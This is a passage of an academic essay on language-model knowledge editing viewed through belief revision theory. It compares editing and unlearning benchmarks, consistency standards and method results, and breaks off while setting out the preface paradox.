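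The database view is a stronger objection to the idea that models are rational than to belief bases. Like a database, a belief base can be inconsistent, and whoever revises it is responsible for making it consistent. But a language model makes a poor database, because nobody can list its records.

Hase and colleagues also question whether an edit counts as belief revision, even if a model has beliefs. A few training steps that make "Cowboy Carter" the most likely answer to a question about Beyoncé's latest album closely resemble ordinary next-word prediction. The model learned from a fixed body of text and then from a fixed set of human ratings, and neither required it to work out what else should change when a fact changes. They also cite contrary evidence from Krasheninnikov and others (2024), who found that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, so models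 may already have some ability to weigh new information.

A believer with a base does not need a special ability to update derived beliefs. The same is true of a language model when it works out an answer from facts it currently affirms, for example by writing "Ana works in Turin" and reasoning from there. If it has memorized the consequence, someone has to find and change that too.

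## When an edit has succeeded

An edit to a closed belief set K succeeds as long as the revised set, K∗p, contains the new belief p. Because K∗p is closed, it also contains every sentence that follows from p and the other surviving beliefs. A believer who accepts that Ana works in Turin, and still believes that Turin is in Italy, also believes that she works in Italy.

No B_n(M) is closed, so for a language model this condition splits into several, and an edited model can meet some and fail others.

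### Four conditions in place of one

Let M∗p be the model M after an edit meant to make it affirm p.

| Condition | In symbols | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | p ∈ B_0(M∗p), in the wording used for the edit | The model immediately completes "Ana works in" with "Turin". |
| Rewordings | p′ ∈ B_0(M∗p) for each rewording p′ of p | It also says "Turin" when asked which city Ana's job is in. |
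| Stability | p ∈ B_n(M∗p) | It still says "Turin" after reasoning in writing. |
| Consequences | If r ∈ B_0(M∗p) and q is a chosen consequence of p and r, then q ∈ B_n(M∗p) | It affirms that Turin is in Italy, and within n steps it concludes that Ana works in Italy. |

The last condition covers only chosen consequences because no model could meet it for all of them.

After revision by a sentence p, a base theory requires only that the new base contain p. If p is "Ana works in Turin", the new base contains "Ana works in Italy" only if someone adds it separately. The theory leaves such consequences to inference, which it assumes never fails. A language model has to do the inferring itself, and it can fail.

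Rewordings are harder to classify. The formal language has a single sentence t for every English way of saying that Ana works in Turin, so any choice of wording is made before the theory applies. If two wordings correspond to different but equivalent sentences, the base needs only one of those sentences.

Stability has no counterpart in the theory. Cn(A) always includes A, so working out more consequences can't remove t. But a language model's written reasoning sometimes overturns its immediate answer, so further reasoning can remove t.

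### Whether the new answer appears

Most tests of editing cover the first two conditions, and recent methods do well on them. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to each of three models, in batches of 100. Each edit replaced a fact the model had got right with a false one from CounterFact. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 97.3% of the edited prompts and 88.7% of the rewordings. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5 7B (97.1% and 91.6%) and GPT-J (98.3% and 95.0%).

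These figures depend heavily on what counts as giving an answer. Park and colleagues required the new object to be the model's top choice at every token. A looser test, common in earlier work, requires only that the new object be more probable than the old one. On Llama 3 8B, one form of fine-tuning (ordinary further training) scored 93.0% on the looser test and 9.9% on the stricter one. In most cases, the new object had become more probable than the old one, but the model would still have written something else.

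The usual score on ZsRE, a set of edits phrased as questions, gives partial credit for each token the model predicts correctly when given the correct earlier tokens. Llama 3 8B scored 35.9% on this measure before any editing.

Text placed before the prompt also matters. Park and colleagues added sentences about the subject, the old object, the new object or something related to one of them. In this test, AlphaEdit averaged 91.0% and MEMIT averaged 74.5%.

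In tests by Cao and colleagues, prompts that cast doubt on the new fact lowered scores much more than rewording did. After ROME had edited Llama 2 7B, the model gave the new answer to every edited prompt and 81% of rewordings, but it scored only 3% and 41% on two kinds of doubtful prompt. Their own method, MEGA, scored 100% and 97% on the same two kinds. MEGA leaves the weights unchanged and pushes the model's internal states towards the new answer whenever a detector classifies a question as relevant to the edit. Its answers resist challenge because it repeats this push for each relevant question, so the high scores are little evidence of how well the new fact fits with the model's other beliefs.

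### The RippleEdits categories

Cohen and others introduced RippleEdits in 2023 to test what else changes when someone edits a fact. It has six categories of question. Suppose an edit makes Dora the sister of a novelist named Alice, who already has a brother, Ben:

| Category | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Name Dora as a sibling when the question uses Alice's pen name. |
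| Logical generalization | Name Alice when asked for Dora's siblings. |
| Compositionality I | Give Dora's profession when asked what Alice's sister does for a living. |
| Compositionality II | Name Dora when asked for the sister of the person who wrote a certain novel by Alice. |
| Preservation | Still name Ben as Alice's sibling. |
| Relation specificity | Give the same answer as before about where Alice was born. |

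The first four categories test the edit's consequences. Even an alias requires a small inference, because the model has to know both names refer to the same person. The two kinds of composition differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In the first, the model starts from the edit and continues to a fact about Dora. In the second, it has to identify Alice from her novel before it can use the edit. The last two categories test whether the edit leaves other facts unchanged.

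Park and colleagues made 100 separate edits from the part of the benchmark that covers well-known entities. SUIT is their own method:

| Category | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Logical generalization | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Compositionality I | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Compositionality II | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Preservation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
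| Relation specificity | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

AlphaEdit carried the new answer over to every alias but to only about a fifth of the logical consequences. MEMIT scored low on aliases, but Dong and colleagues measured 75.7% for it in the same category, so comparing figures from different papers is risky.

The zeros for the second kind of composition could have come from a small sample, since many RippleEdits cases contain no such questions. Cao and colleagues therefore chose 120 cases so that 73 included them. On Llama 2 7B, ROME gave the new answer to 99% of the edited prompts but scored 4% on these questions, and MEMIT scored 3%. On GPT-2 XL, both methods scored 0%.

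A likely explanation is that these methods store the new fact so that the model retrieves it on reaching the end of the subject's name. A question about the novel's author doesn't contain Alice's name, so the model has to work out internally that the question refers to her, and by then the computation may have passed the edited layers. Zhang and colleagues' small models had the same difficulty with the second step of a chain.

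Two methods that act on later layers did better on these questions. On GPT-2 XL, MEGA scored 45%, and SAKE, an earlier method that shifts the last layer's output, scored 35%. These results fit the explanation, but both methods also use a detector to decide when to apply an edit, and the detector may have caused the improvement. Both were less reliable on the edited prompts, with MEGA at 80% and SAKE at 45%.

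*ACE* (2025) presents an editing method for chains of facts and tests whether the edit works through the intermediate entity. The researchers blocked the last of the method's changes to stored values. Activity at the intermediate step persisted, while activity at the final token fell by more than 40%. They call this definitive evidence that the new fact passes through the intended chain, but it is weaker than that, because if the intermediate activity comes from earlier layers, blocking a later change could not have affected it. A better test would be to disable the intermediate step and check whether the final answer disappears.

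MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) consists of multi-hop questions whose answers should change after an edit. Dong and colleagues did not use it, because it mostly tests chains of simple facts and they wanted to test whether a model applies more general rules, such as the one about the first lady.

### Positive and negative ripple rates

A more recent pair of measures gives a different impression of how far edits spread. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* assigns each edit e a set C_c of facts that should change with it and a set C_s of facts that should stay the same:

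- The positive ripple rate, PRR(e), is the share of C_c for which the edited model gives the expected new answer.
- The negative ripple rate, NRR(e), is the share of C_s that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards.

The researchers applied five editing methods to GPT-J, changing only the target fact each time, and averaged the rates over all edits. The mean PRR was 62.5% and the mean NRR was 64.7%. AlphaEdit had a PRR of 66.8% and an NRR of 71.2%, so it spread wanted changes better than average but also did more damage than average. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan edits, did best on both measures, with a PRR of 68.2% and an NRR of 54.5%.

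A PRR of 62.5% is much higher than the 21% that Park and colleagues found for logical generalization. The edits came from RippleEdits, but the researchers generated the expected consequences from logical rules instead of using the RippleEdits questions. Their audit of 200 edits found that 95.1% of the sampled consequences were right, so errors in the answer key probably don't explain the difference. The mix of easy and hard consequences may explain much of it, and so may the choice of model. PRR also counts expected answers that the model already gave before the edit.

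NRR understates the damage to what a model knew, because its denominator includes facts that the model got wrong before the edit, which can never count as losses. The loss rate among the facts in C_s that GPT-J had answered correctly must therefore have been at least as high as the reported rate.

The same work also compares methods on the standard RippleEdits categories, where AlphaEdit scores about 60% on logical generalization. But every method in that comparison also edited the neighbouring facts, including consequences of the target edit. The researchers acknowledge that holding some of those facts back would test generalization better.

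Before changing any weights, their own method, JNO, checks whether the planned change would produce the new answer and the related answers. It leaves the model unchanged if the new answer fails the check or if more than one of the related answers does. On Llama 3 8B, this check rejected 3.7% of the edits. It lowered success on the edited prompts from 98.9% to 96.2%, counting rejected edits as failures, but raised logical generalization from 66.4% to 72.1%.

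### Editing the consequences too

ChainEdit, Dong and colleagues' method, is the clearest case of treating an edit's consequences as something the editor has to write into the model. Its rules come from regularities in Wikidata. For each relation, the researchers sampled 10,000 entity pairs and looked for other relations, or chains of relations, that often connected the same pairs. A person's nationality, for example, is often the country that contains their birthplace. This produced 3,120 candidate rules for the model to rate.

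An edit then proceeds in four steps:

1. Someone asks for a new fact, such as that Alice has a different father.
2. ChainEdit finds a rule that applies, in this case that a person's mother is their father's spouse.
3. It asks the model who the new father's spouse is.
4. It writes both facts into the model, the new father and the new mother.

The third step uses the model's own beliefs, so the model could have made the same inference itself when someone asked about Alice's mother. ChainEdit makes the inference at the time of the edit and stores the result.

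ChainEdit works with several editing methods. On Llama 3 8B, it raised logical generalization from 19.2% to 65.5% for fine-tuning, and from 23.7% to 65.7% for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. But most of the improvement was in the kinds of consequence covered by the rules. When Dong and colleagues combined ChainEdit with MEMIT, accuracy on the two kinds of composition together rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%.

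They also investigated why models miss consequences without ChainEdit, using a variant of MEMIT on Llama 3 8B:

| Questions | Logical generalization | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 19.3% | 33.2% |
| Only those whose linking facts the model knows | 19.5% | 34.6% |
| With the linking fact stated in the prompt | 33.1% | 68.4% |

Removing the questions that depended on unknown facts changed almost nothing, so ignorance of the linking facts is not the main problem. Stating the linking fact in the prompt doubled accuracy on composition, which suggests that the model had trouble recalling that fact at the right moment. Logical generalization improved much less. Its questions often depend on an unstated rule, which the model still had to identify and apply.

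ChainEdit partly supports the closed-set view. If immediate answers matter and the model won't infer them, someone has to add the consequences one by one, as if they were beliefs in their own right. This creates problems that the theory of belief bases would predict. A stored consequence no longer depends on the fact that justified it. If the stored fact about Alice's father is edited again, the one about her mother needs a separate edit, and any consequence that the second round of editing misses will survive from the first. Dong and colleagues also warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as the set of rules expands, so size is a problem even for a modest approximation to closure.

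Rules also don't always determine what follows from an edit. Suppose an edit makes Alice and Dora sisters, but the model gives them different fathers. The editor can satisfy the rule that siblings share a father by changing either Alice's father or Dora's. Dong and colleagues note that the first change would fit a case where Dora's father adopted Alice, and the second a case where Alice's father adopted Dora. ChainEdit represents both options and leaves the choice to the user.

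The closed-set view requires this choice too. K∗p must contain the consequences of p together with whatever other beliefs survive, but which beliefs survive depends on the believer's selection function. A benchmark that accepts only one father as correct therefore settles part of the revision that the closed-set view leaves to the believer. One could argue that the benchmark should accept either father, provided the model's answers are consistent with each other.

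### When the edited model may reason in writing

The tests above mostly score immediate or forced answers. If an edit gives the model a new premise, written reasoning should help it work out the consequences, as it does with facts learned in ordinary training, but the evidence so far is less encouraging.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) compared ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit with fine-tuning. Models edited with the first three methods often answered the edited questions correctly but struggled to use the new facts in reasoning questions, especially when they reasoned in writing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts gave good recall but also did little for reasoning. Training on questions that required reasoning with the new facts worked much better. This fits the idea that a model learns to combine a fact with others only if it has the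 chance to do so during training.

Sometimes a model's reasoning undoes the edit. *CRANE* (2026) examines models that take both images and text and write out their reasoning before they answer. In one example, the reasoning explicitly rejects the edited fact because of what the picture shows. The usual score misses this because it uses teacher forcing, which supplies the expected answer token by token and measures how well the model predicts it. The model writes no reasoning during this test, so an edit can score almost perfectly even if the model would reject it when writing freely. In the notation used here, p is in B_0(M∗p) but not in B_n(M∗p). *CRANE* proposes having another language model read the whole chain of reasoning and check, among other things, whether it uses the right intermediate entity.

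A model that reasons its way back to the old fact may not have done anything wrong, because many test edits are false and a sensible believer would reject some of them. Belief revision theorists have studied operations that allow this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a believer using semi-revision accepts a sentence that contradicts their old beliefs only if it has more epistemic value than those beliefs. But an edit gives the model no evidence for the new fact, so the model can't distinguish a correction from a mistake. Someone who edits the model because Ana really has moved to Turin will see any return to Lyon as a failure.

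Supplying the new fact in the prompt can also disrupt a model's reasoning. To answer which country Ana works in, a model can find her city and then the country that contains it. An edit that moves her to Turin should change the entities but not these steps. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared the sequences of relations in a model's reasoning before and after an edit. The similarity should be close to 1, but none of the tested methods exceeded 0.65. New facts that conflicted with what the model already knew sometimes interrupted the reasoning or changed its steps.

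One response is to train models for this division of labour. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) splits an edited model's task into two functions. The function h maps the edit e and a question q to a chain of reasoning, and g extracts the final answer, g(h(e, q)), from that chain. This is close to the base view, because the edit supplies only a premise and the model derives the consequences when a question requires them.

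### When a removed fact is gone

When the aim is to remove a fact without replacing it, an edit succeeds only if the remaining sentences don't imply that fact. Deleting the sentence itself may not be enough, as with "Ana lives in France" in base B. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the base {p, p∧q, p∨q, p↔q} as another example. Let p stand for "Ana works in Lyon" and q for "Marc works in Lyon". Someone who wants to give up p must delete both p and the conjunction p∧q. Of the sentences that remain, p∨q means that at least one of them works in Lyon, and p↔q means that either both do or neither does. Together these imply that Ana works in Lyon, so one of them must be deleted too.

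For a language model, let M÷p be the model after an attempt to remove p. Again there are several possible conditions:

- p ∉ B_0(M÷p): the model no longer gives the fact immediately.
- p ∉ B_n(M÷p): it doesn't reach the fact by reasoning for n steps either.
- p ∉ Cn(B_n(M÷p)): the fact doesn't follow from the answers the model still gives.

The third condition corresponds to Success for base contraction. It is the strictest because it doesn't depend on the model's own ability to reason. If the model still gives the premises, a person or another model can draw the conclusion. The condition makes sense only for a consistent set of answers.

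In 2024, Ruihan Wu and others studied this requirement, which they called "deep unlearning", using invented families and rules about how relatives are connected. To remove the fact that two people are sisters, a method may also have to remove a fact about their parents. The methods they tested either left the target fact deducible from what remained or removed too many unrelated facts. In Hansson's terms, a good method would remove at least one fact from every kernel that implies the target, and little else.

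Another way to test a removal is to teach the model some of the removed facts again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in 2024 with facts that could not be guessed from one another. Training on some of them restored most of the model's earlier accuracy on the others.

This resembles what happens under the Recovery postulate, by which accepting a belief again restores everything lost in giving it up. Suppose a believer contracts by p∨q, as in the Cleopatra example, giving up two unrelated facts, p and q, and the belief that at least one of them is true. If they later learn p, which implies p∨q, Recovery also restores q, whereas a believer with the base {p, q} gets back only p.

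The retrained models behaved more like closed belief sets than like bases, but probably for a different reason. In a closed set, q returns because the conditional p→q survived the contraction. In the models, the most natural explanation is that the removal had only suppressed the facts, which were still in the weights, and that training on a few of them weakened the suppression of all of them. The mask that recovered original facts after many different edits also suggests this. If this is right, the experiments don't support Recovery as a principle of belief change, because the contraction had not really taken place.

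One could argue that belief depends only on how a model answers, so a model no longer believes a fact it has stopped affirming, whatever its weights contain. That is reasonable if nobody can change the weights, but if users can train the model further, what it would affirm after a little training also matters.

### Failed edits and failed inferences

Suppose an edited model says that Ana works in Turin and that Turin is in Italy, but does not say that she works in Italy. On the closed-set view the revision has failed, whatever the cause, but on the base view the edit may have worked and only the inference failed.

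There is a good case for blaming missed consequences on the model's inference rather than on the edit. Unedited models also miss consequences, and Llama 3 8B answered only 59% of Liu and colleagues' two-hop questions correctly. AlphaEdit's 48% on the first kind of composition doesn't look much worse, although the questions were different. It would be unfair to expect the model to infer more from an edited fact than from any other fact. Blaming the edit for every missed consequence also encourages methods that store more answers without improving the model's reasoning.

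One argument for blaming the edit is that the members of a belief base serve as premises, so a sentence that the model can repeat but can't reason with is hardly a member. A general weakness in reasoning can't explain AlphaEdit's score of zero on the second kind of composition, because models do far better with ordinary facts. It also can't explain a chain of reasoning that begins by rejecting the edited fact. In these cases the edit seems to have changed an answer without giving the model a premise it can use.

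To separate the two explanations, researchers could teach one copy of a model an invented fact through ordinary training and another copy the same fact through an edit, then ask both about the same consequences, allowing each the same amount of written reasoning. If both copies miss a consequence, the problem lies in the inference, and if only the edited copy misses it, the problem lies in the edit. The fact has to be invented so that the model can't have memorized its consequences from other texts.

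Balesni and colleagues found that models trained in the ordinary way on invented facts could combine separately learned facts only when they wrote out their reasoning. So an edited model that misses a consequence when it answers immediately may be doing no worse than a model that learned the fact through ordinary training. If it still can't use the fact when it writes out its reasoning, the edit is more likely to be the cause.

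Neither explanation quite covers a model that answers "France" when asked which country Ana works in. Besides failing to conclude that she works in Italy, the model affirms something that conflicts with what it affirms about Turin.

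## Consistency without closure

After an edit, a model may answer that Ana works in Turin and that she has only one workplace, but still name her when asked who works in the Lyon office. These three answers can't all be true. If we represent the model by a closed belief set, we have to conclude that it believes every sentence of the language, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. From p, we can infer p ∨ q for any q, and from p ∨ q and ¬p, we can infer q.

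In classical logic, the only inconsistent belief set is therefore the whole language. That same set represents both a model that contradicts itself only about Ana's job and one that contradicts itself about everything.

### Locating a conflict in a base

Let D = {l, t, ¬(l∧t)}, where l is again "Ana works in Lyon", t is "Ana works in Turin" and ¬(l∧t) is the one-workplace rule. The closure of D is the whole language, but D has only three members. The base {f, ¬f, l}, for someone who both affirms and denies that Ana lives in France (f), has the same closure but different members. The four sentences l, ¬l, t and ¬t alone can form 16 bases, seven of which are inconsistent.

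We can locate a conflict by finding the kernels of a contradiction (⊥), which are the inconsistent subsets of the base that become consistent if any one member is removed. D has only one kernel, D itself, because any two of its members are compatible: Ana may have two jobs, or only the one in Lyon, or only the one in Turin. Adding "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" to the base leaves the kernel unchanged, so that sentence is not part of the conflict. In {f, ¬f, l}, the only kernel is {f, ¬f}, so l is not part of the conflict either.

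Some conflicts appear only when a general rule is applied. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an edit changes Alice's father. The edited model gives Carol as her father and Mary as Carol's spouse, but still gives Rose as Alice's mother. The kernel contains these three answers, the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse, and the assumption that Mary and Rose are different people. ChainEdit would replace the answer about Rose, but giving up the rule, which has many exceptions, would also resolve the conflict.

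### Consolidation

Consolidation makes an inconsistent base consistent by removing some of its members. Hansson introduced it in 1991, and the usual way to carry it out is to contract by a contradiction:

A! = A÷⊥

For D, the remainders are its three pairs of sentences, so the result depends on what the believer prefers to keep:

| Preference | D! | Where Ana works |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer and the rule | {t, ¬(l∧t)} | Turin only |
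| The old answer and the rule | {l, ¬(l∧t)} | Lyon only |
| Both answers | {l, t} | Both cities |
| None (full meet) | ∅ | No view |

Whichever they choose, they keep their belief about water, because it belongs to no kernel of ⊥.

We can apply the same formula to an inconsistent belief set, but the result is useless. Every inconsistent belief set is the same set, the whole language. Its remainders are the largest consistent sets of sentences, each of which describes one possible world in full. A believer who selects one remainder ends up with an opinion about everything, and one who selects all of them keeps only the tautologies. Consolidation can't take account of what the believer thought before because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, all distinctions have been lost by then.

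A defender of belief sets could give each believer a different selection function, as with Abe and Bob. But the function would then have to encode everything the believer held before the contradiction arose, and the belief set would add no information.

AGM's Consistency postulate guarantees consistency for a believer who starts out consistent or who can remove every inconsistency with one revision. It gives no way to describe the particular inconsistencies of a language model trained on texts that contradict each other.

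### Adding first or removing first

Because inconsistent bases differ from one another, a believer can pass through one on the way to a consistent base. This gives two ways to revise a base by p:

- Internal revision: A∗p = (A÷¬p) ∪ {p}. The believer first removes whatever implies ¬p, and for a moment has no view on p.
- External revision: A∗p = (A ∪ {p})÷¬p. The believer first adds p, and for a moment holds an inconsistent base.

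Take the base {l, ¬(l∧t)} and the news t. Internal revision removes l or the rule (or both) and then adds t. External revision adds t first, which gives D, and then removes l or the rule. The possible results are the same, but external revision lets the choice depend more closely on the news. Suppose the news is instead "Ana works in Turin, but only at weekends". The believer might now prefer to keep l and give up the rule. Under internal revision, they can't treat the two pieces of news differently, because both conflict with exactly the same subsets of the old base, and so by Uniformity the contraction must remove the same sentences. Under external revision the choice can differ, because the base being contracted already includes the news and so is different each time.

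Changing a model's weights resembles revision only on the edited prompt. A model's probabilities for the next token sum to 1, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others. If "Turin" rises to 95% after "Ana works in", then "Lyon" can have at most 5% there. But this constraint applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't remove "Lyon" from the model's answers to other prompts, and the usual editing methods have no separate step that does. Such an edit is most like an external revision that stops after adding the new sentence and before restoring consistency.

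*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the old fact is still available after an edit. The researchers placed text that mentioned the old answer before the edited prompt, such as a Wikipedia summary of the old answer or a question like "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?". Without this text, Llama 3 8B, edited with AlphaEdit, gave the new answer to every edited prompt. It returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases with the Wikipedia summary and 34.5% with the question. The researchers selected test cases that showed the effect, so these percentages don't estimate how common it is.

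They also transplanted internal states from runs with the added text into runs without it. In the later layers, states from the end of the prompt were enough to make the old answer more probable than the new one. Certain attention modules in those layers raised the old answer's probability, while the feed-forward modules lowered it. Some of this could be copying, since the added text always contained the old answer, but the new answer had clearly not displaced the old one permanently.

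An editor could try to remove the old fact before writing the new one, which would be closer to internal revision. *CoME* (2025) takes a related approach by building unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge, into the editing method.

### Three standards for a model

Asking whether a model is consistent can mean at least three things:

| Standard | In symbols | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
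| Direct consistency | For no p are both p and ¬p in B_0(M). | Two short answers per sentence and wording |
| n-step consistency | For no p are both p and ¬p in B_n(M). | Two answers with up to n steps of reasoning each |
| Full consistency | Cn(B_n(M)) is not the whole language. | A translation into logic, then a search that can take exponential time |

A model that immediately affirms all three members of D and denies none of them is directly consistent with respect to those sentences. If it then infers ¬t from l and the rule while still affirming t, it fails n-step consistency. If it never draws that inference, it fails only full consistency.

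Full consistency implies n-step consistency for the same n, because the closure of a set containing both p and ¬p contains every sentence. But a model can be n-step consistent without being directly consistent, if reasoning removes a contradiction in its immediate answers. A model that affirms p immediately and ¬p after reasoning may be both directly and n-step consistent, since its immediate answers and its answers after reasoning can each be consistent on their own.

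Testing direct consistency on a list of 10,000 sentences takes 20,000 short answers, or 200,000 if the tester tries each sentence in ten wordings. If the model is allowed 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, the 20,000 answers could take as many as 10 million tokens. Sampled reasoning varies from run to run, so the tester may need to repeat this several times. Even then, the model might reach a contradiction about a sentence that is not on the list.

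Comparing the answers two at a time would take about 50 million comparisons and still miss the conflict in D, which involves three sentences. There are about 167 billion sets of three. A better way to check full consistency is to translate all the answers into logic and give them to a solver. REFLEX, a system that keeps explicit beliefs beside a model, does this on a small scale. Solvers often work well in practice, but, as with recognizing tautologies, no known method is fast in every case. A truth table for 300 atomic sentences would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. If the sentences also need "every" and "some", no procedure can settle every case.

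The translation may well be the harder part, because someone has to decide when two wordings express the same sentence and add rules such as ¬(l∧t) that people rarely state.

### Contradictions in immediate answers

The most direct test of an edited model is to put "not" into the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They tested nine editing methods, with 2,000 edits from each of four collections. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer this often:

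| Collection of edits | Edited prompt | Prompt with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every method fails entirely on all four collections. The last row doesn't support this, and the other methods also scored between 4% and 9% there. A comparison with unedited facts would show how much of the effect comes from editing, as it would for the negated prompts that Qin and colleagues used.

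They also tried writing the negation into the model. After edits such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", models edited with AlphaEdit were given the same sentence without "not" to complete. In 83.0% of the Multi-CounterFact cases, they gave the answer the edit was meant to exclude. Editing in ¬p is therefore a poor way to remove p, and can even introduce it.

A completion is only weak evidence of what a model affirms, so their true-or-false test is better evidence. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT, completed 93.4% of the Multi-CounterFact prompts with the new answer. When asked to judge the same facts as complete statements, it gave answers that matched the edit only 37.3% of the time. For at least 56% of the edits, the model gave the new answer but did not judge it true. When it completes a prompt with "English" but judges the corresponding statement false, it violates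 direct consistency, because both p and ¬p are in B_0(M).

An edit can also conflict with a reversed relation. If an edit changes Alice's husband from Ben to Carl, a model that still names Alice as Ben's wife contradicts the edit, assuming nobody has two spouses. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied when the reversed fact changes too. They trained models with 206 million weights from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out who was whose father or mother, which a model could infer from the other relations. All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could supply the missing ones. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made success more likely but did not guarantee it.

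Kim and colleagues then changed one woman's husband at a time. Both kinds of model almost always named the new husband. The models that had inferred the missing parents usually also named the new husband's wife and children correctly, but the others almost never did.

The successful models seem to represent a relation r as a matrix M_r, such that the score sᵀM_r o is high when the relation holds between two people whom the model represents by the internal states s and o. Since sᵀM_r o = oᵀM_rᵀs, transposing the matrix for "husband" gives a matrix for "wife", and the researchers confirmed that the transposed matrix identified the right people. If both directions of the relation depend on the same representation of a person, one edit to it can change both. It is still unknown whether large models trained on ordinary text represent any relations this way.

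Two edits can also conflict with each other. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a set of such pairs, and *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) uses a similar test. In a reverse conflict, one edit might change Alice's husband to Ben, and a later one might change Carl's wife to Alice. In a composite conflict, the two edits contradict each other only when combined with a third fact that neither changes. The Conflict Score is the share of cases in which the newer fact is more probable than the older one after both edits. A model could get a perfect score and still be inconsistent, because the older fact may be more probable when the prompt is worded differently.

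### Contradictions along a chain of questions

In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) use a standard close to n-step consistency. They call a fact "deep edited" up to n steps if nobody can deduce the old version in n or fewer steps from what the model still affirms. In their main example, they used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. The edit passed the usual test perfectly, but the model still placed Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts. Of 100 chains of questions that had led from Harry to Hogwarts before the edit, 80 still did afterwards.

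Here the tester chooses the chain of questions, and the model only has to answer one at a time. Many of the chains also make the old fact plausible without strictly implying it. But a person using the model could easily follow such a chain by accident and conclude that Harry went to Hogwarts after all.

The full benchmark has 24 one-step chains, 227 three-step chains and 619 five-step chains, and people reviewed all of them by hand. Baser and colleagues stopped at five steps because longer chains were less informative.

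They also measured how far each method preserved related facts. The recovery score compares the probability of getting through each chain before and after the edit, so lower is better:

| Method on Llama 3 8B | Recovery of the old fact | Preservation of related facts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| ROME | 0.134 | 0.685 |

ROME broke most of the chains but damaged other facts the most. As with deep unlearning, a better method would give up one sentence from each chain and little else. The preservation score leaves out facts about Harry, so a method isn't penalized for giving up his place in Gryffindor, but it is penalized for giving up the fact that Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts. Giving up his place in Gryffindor seems a sensible incision if the new information is only about Harry.

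### Written reasoning that returns to the old fact

The conflict can also become explicit in a model's reasoning. In examples from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, a version of Qwen3 learned that the official language of Japan is Swedish. Asked about the home country of the author of *Naruto*, it recalled this, then wrote that the language is "in reality" Japanese and answered accordingly. In another case it called the new fact "fictional".

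This resembles semi-revision, which the Encyclopedia constructs by adding the new sentence to the base and then consolidating: A?p = (A ∪ {p})!. Consolidation may remove p itself, which means the believer rejects the new sentence. But the model consolidates only the premises it is using for one answer, so the conflict remains.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often edited models state a new fact and then deny it. They asked about each fact directly and also with a prompt that offered the old and new answers as options and told the model to describe the subject before choosing. Another language model judged the responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, with edits from the two-hop part of MQuAKE, the rate was 29.4% for AlphaEdit, 24.2% for MEMIT and 47.3% for AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning. Direct questions alone produced lower rates, between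 4.1% and 29.3% depending on the method.

Li and colleagues argue that this is an inherent flaw of overwriting isolated facts. As evidence, they forced an unedited Qwen2.5 7B to begin its answer with the new fact, and it went on to deny that fact 95.6% of the time. But an unedited model still has its old belief, so it should correct a false statement it was forced to make. Edited models deny the new fact less often, which suggests that editing weakens the old belief, though not enough.

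Their remedy is more persuasive than their diagnosis. When they added a story that explained the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to dismantle the Eiffel Tower and move it to Rome, the rate for the forced answers fell from 95.6% to 6.6%. They then trained models to reason as if they had read the story. After this training, self-refutation was 6.5% on Llama 3.1 and 5.8% on Qwen2.5, compared with 22.7% and 54.4% after the same training without the story.

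The story probably works because it turns a revision into an update. "The tower stood in Paris" and "The tower stands in Rome" are compatible, so the model can keep most of its earlier beliefs as beliefs about the past. The same approach would suit Ana's case if she has changed jobs, but if she never worked in Lyon, a story about her move would introduce another false belief.

### The preface paradox

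These results are failures only if a model ought to be consistent, and there is a well-known argument that even a careful believer need not be. David Makinson, later one of the originators of AGM, published it in *The Paradox of the Preface* in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that books like hers always contain mistakes, so she apologizes in the preface for those that remain. If the book makes 300 claims, s₁ to s₃₀₀, we can set out the argument as follows:

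1. She reasonably believes each of s₁, …, s₃₀₀.
2. She reasonably believes that at least one of them is false, ¬(s₁ ∧ … ∧ s₃₀₀).
3. If it is reasonable to believe each of several sentences, it is reasonable to believe their conjunction.
4. It is never reasonable to believe both a sentence and its negation.

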